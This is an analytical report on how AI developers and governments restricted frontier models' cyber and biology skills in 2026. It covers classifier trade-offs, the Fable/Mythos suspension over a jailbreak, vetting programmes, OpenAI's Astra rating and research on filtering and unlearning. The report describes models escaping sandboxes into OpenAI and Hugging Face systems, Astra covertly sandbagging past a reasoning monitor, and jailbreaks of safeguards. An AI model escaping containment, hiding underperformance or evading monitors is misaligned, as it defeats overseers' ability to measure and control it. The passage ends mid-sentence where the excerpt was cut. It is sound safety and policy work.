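Most of the users blocked at either setting are honest, because honest users far outnumber attackers. The wide margin stops 9 more attackers and blocks 17,982 more honest users, or 1,998 for each extra attacker. It is worth having only if stopping one attacker prevents more than about 2,000 times the harm caused by blocking one honest user.

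That could easily be true for cybersecurity. One attack could close a hospital for a week, while an honest user whose request goes to Opus 4.8 may lose only a little time. Blocking a fifth of all honest requests would be much harder to justify for persuasive writing, because it would annoy a great many people and most successful misuse, such as a bad op-ed, does little damage.

The example also shows why it makes sense to offer two versions of the model. Vetting changes who is making the requests that the classifiers screen. Suppose it reduces the share of malicious users to 1 in 100,000. The wide margin would then block about 20,200 honest users for each attacker stopped, so there would be little reason to keep it for the vetted group.

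Attackers can try more than once. If the wide setting misses 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why Anthropic needs records of past traffic to spot people who keep trying.

A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic later classified all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June as this kind, including the one that led to the suspension.

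### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards within days of the launch and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. He then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

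Late that afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls. Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign national could use them, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said that complying meant disabling both models for all customers. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

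Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick's letter justified the export controls by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models. Officials gave the press a broader account. They claimed in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. A senior official accused Anthropic of not taking requests for a fix seriously. Another called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the privacy association IAPP.

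People close to Anthropic dispute this. They told Fox Business that the company was in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, received no details in the first call and never refused to fix anything. One also said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

The government already had doubts about how Anthropic chose its trusted users. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency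 controls even before Fable's launch. This suggests the order was partly about vetting, although the public argument was about classifiers.

The order was also legally unusual. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote access to software isn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and it had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order, and nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift it. In July, a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

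Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard. This objection is strong because many security experts believe people can jailbreak every current model in some way.

### What weaker models could do

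Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether Amazon's technique had given anyone abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws as Fable. In one case, Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work.

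This is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little or no uplift. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because a determined attacker might have gone further with it than Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the conclusion, but it reports that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Officials had claimed that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full abilities, which would be far more serious. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not check that claim.

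Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more. Some users thought Fable had become less intelligent when it returned in July. According to the blogger paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), an outside benchmarking group soon found that the model was the same but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

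If Anthropic's account is right, the new classifier blocked harmless requests from honest programmers to fix something that was never dangerous. The government could reply that a safety margin is only useful if it holds, and that small breaches should be fixed before a serious one occurs. Which view is right depends on how many harmless requests the classifier blocked.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again before Fable 5. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. This makes sense if officials put more trust in knowing who the users were than in classifiers that had to work on everyone.

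The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards.

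### Four ways to judge a jailbreak

The dispute had no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak must be before a company or government should act. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
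| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works in one or two tries |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

Capability gain and breadth concern *g* in the earlier formula, which is how much the model improves an attacker's chances. The other two factors concern *l*, the share of bad users who get past the control. None of the four directly measures the number of attackers or the damage each could do, though Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. In such a case, Anthropic would begin deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

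The criteria are more useful than asking whether a jailbreak exists, since one nearly always will. But the June proposal did not weight them or set a score at which a government should step in. Also, if capability gain is measured against other available models, the same jailbreak will score lower each year as those models get better at hacking, even if the total danger is rising. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about "risk creep" in biology applies here too.

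A shared scale might not have prevented the June dispute either. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on capability gain and breadth by Anthropic's account, but near the top on both by the officials' account. The two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak could do, and a scoring system can't settle that unless both examine the same evidence.

### Giving defenders the results without the model

In August, Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 without letting more people prompt it. Business customers could have the model scan their code through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with suggested patches but gives customers no way to ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes plans to build the model into other companies' security tools.

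This separates the helpful use from the harmful one better than a classifier does, because it limits the model's output and doesn't require judging why someone asked. A list of flaws can still help an attacker if the code belongs to someone else, so the product depends on customers scanning only their own code. Persuasion would be harder to package this way, because the persuasive text is itself the product.

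Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In its published scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, Fable trailed Mythos by 5.1 points. The two are the same model, so the gap measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. paddo notes that tasks unrelated to hacking had triggered those safeguards. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the weaker fallback model. These are still failures, but less dangerous than an attack that reached Mythos's skills.

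### From hand-picked partners to applications

Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a small set of vetted organisations. In October, Anthropic opened it to applications through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only less capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the same reason for the vetting as for the blocks on its public models, that cybersecurity is "inherently dual use". The programme has three tiers, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

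| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised trial attacks, writing exploits | Authorised trial attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
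| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The checks get stricter as the work gets more dangerous. Individuals who want Defense Access must prove their identity with an official document and describe their work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Smaller firms can instead show that they have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and have done recent work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. It bans uses including extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference in all tiers.

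An identity check can't reveal intentions, and organisations vouch for many of their own security measures. But an attacker who has shown a passport is easier to trace than one with an anonymous account, and the most dangerous permissions require a professional record that would be hard to fake. The route for small firms and individuals partly addresses the worry about kingmakers, although Anthropic still decides who gets access and can withdraw it at its sole discretion.

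Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fable still blocks most biology research, but the blocked biology requests now go to the newer Claude Opus 5. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

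In the invented example, if the number of blocks fell 60% from the wide setting and the classifier still stopped the same 99 attackers, it would block about 80 honest users per attacker instead of 202. That would be a large improvement without weakening security. But the number of blocks can't show whether security stayed the same. Attackers make up only 99 of the 20,079 people whom the wide setting blocks, so the total would barely change if the classifier missed 20 more of them. Only tests in which people try to break the safeguards could reveal that loss.

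Anthropic widened access to Mythos as the model's skill kept growing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws in a test, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Seven months after Anthropic limited Mythos to a dozen large companies, independent researchers could apply for the stronger version and expect an answer in two days. Biomedical researchers can apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

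This reverses the usual rule that a more capable model calls for more selective access. Anthropic justifies it by saying that Glasswing was meant to give defenders a limited period to fix flaws before similar models reached everyone. Given what the company conceded in October, it is doubtful that they have fixed enough. Approving more users also gives thieves more accounts to steal, and a thief with a stolen account bypasses the vetting. From 15 December, Anthropic will require even Defense Access users to have phishing-resistant logins and will stop letting them use long-lived access keys.

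## OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold and the Astra model

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy had no cyber threshold for deciding when to restrict Mythos. OpenAI had set one in advance, and in September 2026 it released Astra, its first model to reach the top level.

### Thresholds that name a task

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity. At each level, a model needs to meet only one of two conditions:

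| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Secure the model, and add safeguards before outside release and large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Build working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |

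A hardened system is one with strong, up-to-date defences. OpenAI's framework for Californian and European law uses nearly the same wording for the upper two of its three cyber tiers. The lowest tier covers help that is no better than public resources, or that relies on known attack methods.

These levels are easier to test than persuasiveness because an exploit either works or fails. In ExploitGym, one of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model is given a known flaw and must use it to break into another machine and retrieve a secret string. A second AI system checks that the model used the intended flaw. Unlike in persuasion tests, testers don't have to recruit volunteers or decide how many points a belief must shift to count as a substantial change. They can also have the model carry out the dangerous task itself in a closed laboratory, which they can't do when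 the task is swinging an election.

The definitions leave a lot to judgement. A test can show that one exploit works, but someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which compares six companies' thresholds, found that nearly all of them treat finding unknown flaws as a major sign of danger. It also found little agreement on security best practice, so two companies could disagree about whether a target was well protected.

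### Whether an exploit has a direction

Naming a task makes the threshold easier to check, but the same skill can still be used for attack or defense. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke into a browser and an operating system. The testers then asked it to write reports and patches for the flaws it had used, and OpenAI passed the findings to the software's maintainers.

The Critical threshold describes a level of skill at which *h*, the harm from one successful misuse, could be enormous. OpenAI's scenarios for Astra include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. As in biology, the link between skill and harm comes from the scenarios, because the threshold itself doesn't mention these outcomes.

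Other companies have tried to put more of that link into the threshold itself. These definitions date from January 2026:

| Company | What the model can do | What the definition adds to skill |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | The user's starting ability |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | The amount of harm |
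| Meta | Find and reliably exploit critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them | The race between attackers and defenders |

Meta's wording comes closest to capturing whether a model helps attackers more than defenders. If defenders with the same model could always patch first, the model would stay below this threshold no matter how skilled it was. But Meta would have to forecast how quickly defenders work, which it can't learn from testing the model. Another of Meta's cyber thresholds covers widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams, a form of harmful persuasion that most companies have no threshold for.

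### The "cannot rule out" rule

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

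The announcement followed a rule that OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't show that the model is below it, even without direct evidence. The rule exists because a test might not bring out everything a model can do, so the result is only a minimum estimate of the model's abilities.

Google DeepMind has the same rule. At first it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its threshold for weapons of mass destruction, but further analysis showed that the model had not. A false alarm like that can delay useful work, but the delay is reasonable when misuse could be catastrophic. OpenAI can't apply the rule to manipulation, though, because it has set no manipulation threshold.

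A model that deliberately underperforms could defeat the rule. Researchers instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's spoiled answers, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. This makes a future finding that a model is below the threshold harder to trust. It doesn't weaken the evidence that Astra is dangerous, since a model can't fake a working exploit by underperforming.

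### What OpenAI paused

Some of OpenAI's caution came from an accident involving other models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, during internal hacking tests, models with reduced safeguards escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.

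In August, the company also paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and encryption of the model's weights. Whenever Astra worked as an agent, even in training, monitors read its reasoning and could trigger a security response to interrupt it. According to Constantin, the new monitoring required about 20% extra computing.

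OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher standards for their safety and security. It restarted one large run on 28 August and formally rated Astra as Critical four days later.

It is debatable whether this amounted to the halt the framework required. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI had yet to write the Critical standard and had to stop further development until it did. But OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls while it strengthened its protections. The company could argue that it allowed only work that met the new requirements. Outsiders can't fully check this, because the system card only summarises the internal report on Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged that Astra met it.

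### Why OpenAI settled on Critical

Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly every hacking test:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software of the kinds used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 targets | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real products | 34 of 226 challenges | 86 of 226 |
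| Long, multi-step attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known flaws in a browser component into attacks, but memory may have inflated that score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

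The most direct evidence came from two long trials in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas or guidance. Astra had the targets' source code, access to the web, and up to 64 subagents, which are AI agents working under its direction. In the browser trial, Astra took 29 hours to break out of the protections of a version that lacked some of the usual defences, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system trial, it took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

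Irregular's results were less clear. Astra's successes included finding serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, which may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's trials. The two organisations may also have meant different things by "hardened", the problem the Frontier Model Forum had pointed out.

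OpenAI could have read the threshold strictly and kept Astra at High, since one browser and one operating system are hardly "many" systems. Its more cautious reading was sensible, because an evaluation shows only the minimum a model can do, and underestimating this skill could be very harmful.

Google DeepMind had faced a similar decision in November 2025 and reached the opposite conclusion, rating Gemini 3 Pro above its alert threshold for hacking but below the critical level. The model solved 11 of 12 challenges, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. It used an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but experts counted them because they judged that it could probably have solved them properly. The model stayed below the critical level because it did not complete any of the simulated attacks.

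That conclusion depends on how well the ability to complete an entire attack measures potential harm. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns how much a model helps attackers. To estimate this, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what each phase had cost and how much AI might reduce that cost. A model that handled four stages of an attack but left the fifth to a person could save the attacker a lot of money, yet it would score zero on the simulated attacks. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards even though it had rated the model below the critical level.

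### Astra's public safeguards

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Two days earlier, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Like Anthropic with Fable and Mythos, OpenAI left those capabilities in the model and gave most users a restricted version.

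The public version has several safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and it refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. A fast classifier also flags cybersecurity content for a second AI system, which can block the answer. For ordinary users, these checks restrict large-scale searches for flaws and attacks that chain several exploits together. Accounts that look risky get stricter refusals.

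Another monitor checks for harmful actions that no user asked for. It reads Astra's reasoning and can pause or end a task, though on some developer interfaces it can only send an alert. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

Four outside companies looked for ways around the safeguards against misuse and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safety rules, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing.

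### Trusted access through Daybreak

Many defenders had complained that leading models refused to help with too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded with Daybreak, a trusted access programme with two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives vetted defenders OpenAI's ordinary models with fewer cyber restrictions. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work, such as trial attacks.

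OpenAI measured how often its models completed security tasks with standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attacker | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Blue therefore restores much of the ability that OpenAI's safeguards keep from the public. Some limits remain, and even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. In the earlier formula, Blue raises *k*, the share of good users who get the skill, but *l*, the share of bad users who get it, stays low only if the vetting keeps attackers out.

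Individuals must verify their identity and turn on extra account security, and organisations can apply on behalf of whole teams. OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to add Blue users in phases. Its threat model includes attackers who take over a trusted user's account or spread an attack across several accounts so that each step looks harmless.

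Some defenders benefit without using the model themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which security and consulting firms, such as Cloudflare and Accenture, use the models on their customers' behalf. The firm keeps the access and agrees the limits of each job with the customer. This could help organisations without their own security experts. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports that the wider programme covers thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, plus Daybreak access and technical help.

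### Withholding a discovery

Besides vetting who can use a skill, a company can limit what it publishes of the skill's output, as OpenAI did with the previously unknown flaws that Astra found in the browser and the operating system. OpenAI published the results of the trials but withheld the products' names, their detailed configurations and how the exploits worked, because some systems might still be unpatched.

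This kind of secrecy does little to hinder defenders, as long as the software's maintainers get the details they need to write a patch. Honest users can still use the model for everything else.

The protection may not last, however. Another company's model might find the same flaws, and so might a customer who got past Astra's safeguards. Attackers could also learn about flaws from the patches themselves. Astra was given the patch for each flaw when it got its perfect score on ExploitBench, so an attacker with a similar model could use a published patch to work out an exploit and attack any system that hadn't installed the patch.

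OpenAI's Critical definition counts only working exploits and attacks, so it may also miss some discoveries worth withholding. For example, a mathematical weakness in widely used cryptography would not count until someone built an attack from it.

For persuasion, the closest thing to a method worth withholding would be a training technique that makes models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues published one that made a small downloadable model about as persuasive as a leading model. Keeping such a technique secret would do less good than keeping a cyberattack method secret, because nobody can prepare a patch against persuasion in the meantime.

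## Removing the skill: filtered data, unlearning and selective training

The safeguards on Fable, Mythos and Astra work only while their developers control the models. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards, and so can anyone who downloads weights that a developer has published. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that models with published weights are very difficult to guard or monitor, and that nobody can withdraw them after release. Capability suppression could still help, because a stolen or published model would lack the skill.

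A developer can suppress a skill at several stages. A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Data filtering removes documents about the unwanted subject before pretraining. A classifier scores each document for how much it concerns that subject, and the developer removes those that score above a cut-off.

Unlearning starts with a trained model. The developer gathers one set of texts for the model to forget and another for it to keep, then adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the first set and as well as before on the second.

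Selective training changes what the model learns during training. For example, a developer might leave hacking exercises out of the training that follows pretraining, or confine what the model learns about viruses to a part of the network that the developer can later delete.

### From unlearning to filtering

Earlier research concentrated on unlearning, which doesn't require training a new model. RMU, a widely used method from 2024, pushes the model's internal response to forbidden text towards random noise. Such methods seemed to work until someone fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further on new text). A few hundred steps usually brought the knowledge back, so unlearning had probably hidden it without erasing it.

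In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether ignorance would last longer in a model that had never learned the material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One was trained on all the text, and the others on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons.

The filter first flagged any training document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones that another AI model had drawn up from about 24,000 biology documents. A classifier then reviewed the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8–9% of the total. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

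The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to bioweapons. A model can score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options together.

On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts how a model processes harmful text. Filtering had only minor effects on general knowledge tests, which included school and college biology.

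The filtered models' main advantage was that they withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as the unlearning methods could. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about bioweapons.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing power. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 making the test questions and the documents that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning, and those were only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

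Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. The filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, as a web search might. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

### How much knowledge Anthropic's filter removed

In the same month, Anthropic researchers published a similar study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They trained pairs of models, one on all the data and one on data without material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin above chance by a third. Scores in ordinary chemistry and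 biology did not fall significantly.

This result is modest because two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained, and the unfiltered model had little of it to begin with. The study also didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

Even deciding which documents to remove was difficult. The classifier that best recognised harmful documents in a trial on artificial examples needed too much computing power to run on all the training data. When Chen and colleagues used it to double-check documents flagged by a less demanding classifier, the resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

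Outsiders know little about how filtering works in commercial models. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. The magazine reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its downloadable model. O'Brien has written that the positive results from his team and Anthropic are hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

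### Medicine as a stand-in for weapons

Small models know too little about weapons for researchers to measure well how much of that knowledge a method removes, so some newer experiments try to remove medical knowledge instead while preserving knowledge of biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed words and phrases rather than whole documents, which keeps the rest of a page that mentions a disease once.

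The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents had only the effect of cutting computing about thirtyfold. The models scored around chance on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse on multiple-choice tests of biology and other subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with selective training in *DETER*. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table gives results for a model with about a billion parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers to test questions, so a bigger increase means the model has lost more knowledge.

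| Method | Increase in medical loss | Increase in biology loss | Fine-tuning needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 100,000 tokens |
| Filtering words and phrases | 3.04 | 1.01 | 230,000 tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 150,000 tokens |
| Filtering documents, with reverse steps during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2,090,000 tokens |

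Unlearning seems to remove the most medical knowledge when models are tested before any fine-tuning. But an attacker could restore the skill by fine-tuning the model on very little text, so a company that tested only the finished model might conclude that it was safely below a capability threshold when it was not. Evaluators should therefore try to restore a suppressed skill before they count it as gone.

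The reverse steps made the removal about 20 times as durable as filtering documents alone did, and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than filtering words and phrases. But about two million tokens is only around 0.01% of the model's training text.

These figures look much worse for filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted relearning over hundreds of millions of tokens of further training, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a skill as restored once the model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specialised facts. A model can presumably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns their content. The studies also differed in model size and subject, so neither set of figures gives a general estimate of how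 long the effect of filtering lasts.

### Restoring the skill for $80

Filtering is also a common safeguard for specialised biology models, which developers usually release for anyone to download. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the data.

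In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. The researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. Filtering lowered the largest model's average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and left its score on other proteins almost unchanged.

The results behind that average vary widely between viruses. The score fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The filter had removed influenza proteins too, but the model could apparently predict their mutations almost as well from what it had learned about other proteins. An evaluator who looked only at the average could therefore miss that filtering had hardly affected the model's predictions for a virus known to cause pandemics.

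Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. An attacker would need the sequences, but the researchers took theirs from a public database. This suggests that the shortage of good data O'Brien and colleagues were counting on may not exist for every kind of biological knowledge.

Someone also has to restore the skill in a downloadable model only once. That person can then post the new version online, where others can use it without knowing how to fine-tune a model.

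### A part of the model that the developer can delete

Filtering a skill out of the training data denies it to every user, including those who need it. A developer could train one model with the skill and another without it, but training two leading models would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, GRAM, which needs only one training run.

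GRAM adds a small module of extra neurons to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, it learns in the usual way. When it trains on text about viruses, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but most or all of the learning happens in the virus module. The developer can later delete that module from the public version and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory.

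The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module removed the subject almost as well as filtering would have, and the removal was about as hard to reverse. They also tried an unlearning method for comparison, but fine-tuning restored almost all the knowledge it had removed.

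GRAM also handled poorly labelled data better than filtering did. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training text, filtering let much of the sensitive material through, while GRAM still directed much of it to the right module.

Anthropic collaborated on the research but has not used GRAM in its commercial models. The experiments measured only how well the models predicted text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also warns that some skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

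As models grew, deleting a module set them further back relative to a complete model of the same size, but larger models were still better at the deleted subject than smaller ones. Capability thresholds are set in absolute terms, so a large enough model could cross one even with the relevant module removed.

### The attempt to reduce hacking skill in Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released its commercial model Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after announcing Project Glasswing, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. Anthropic didn't explain in the release announcement how it did this or what drawbacks it had.

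The test results that Mowshowitz summarised in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* from the model's system card give some indication:

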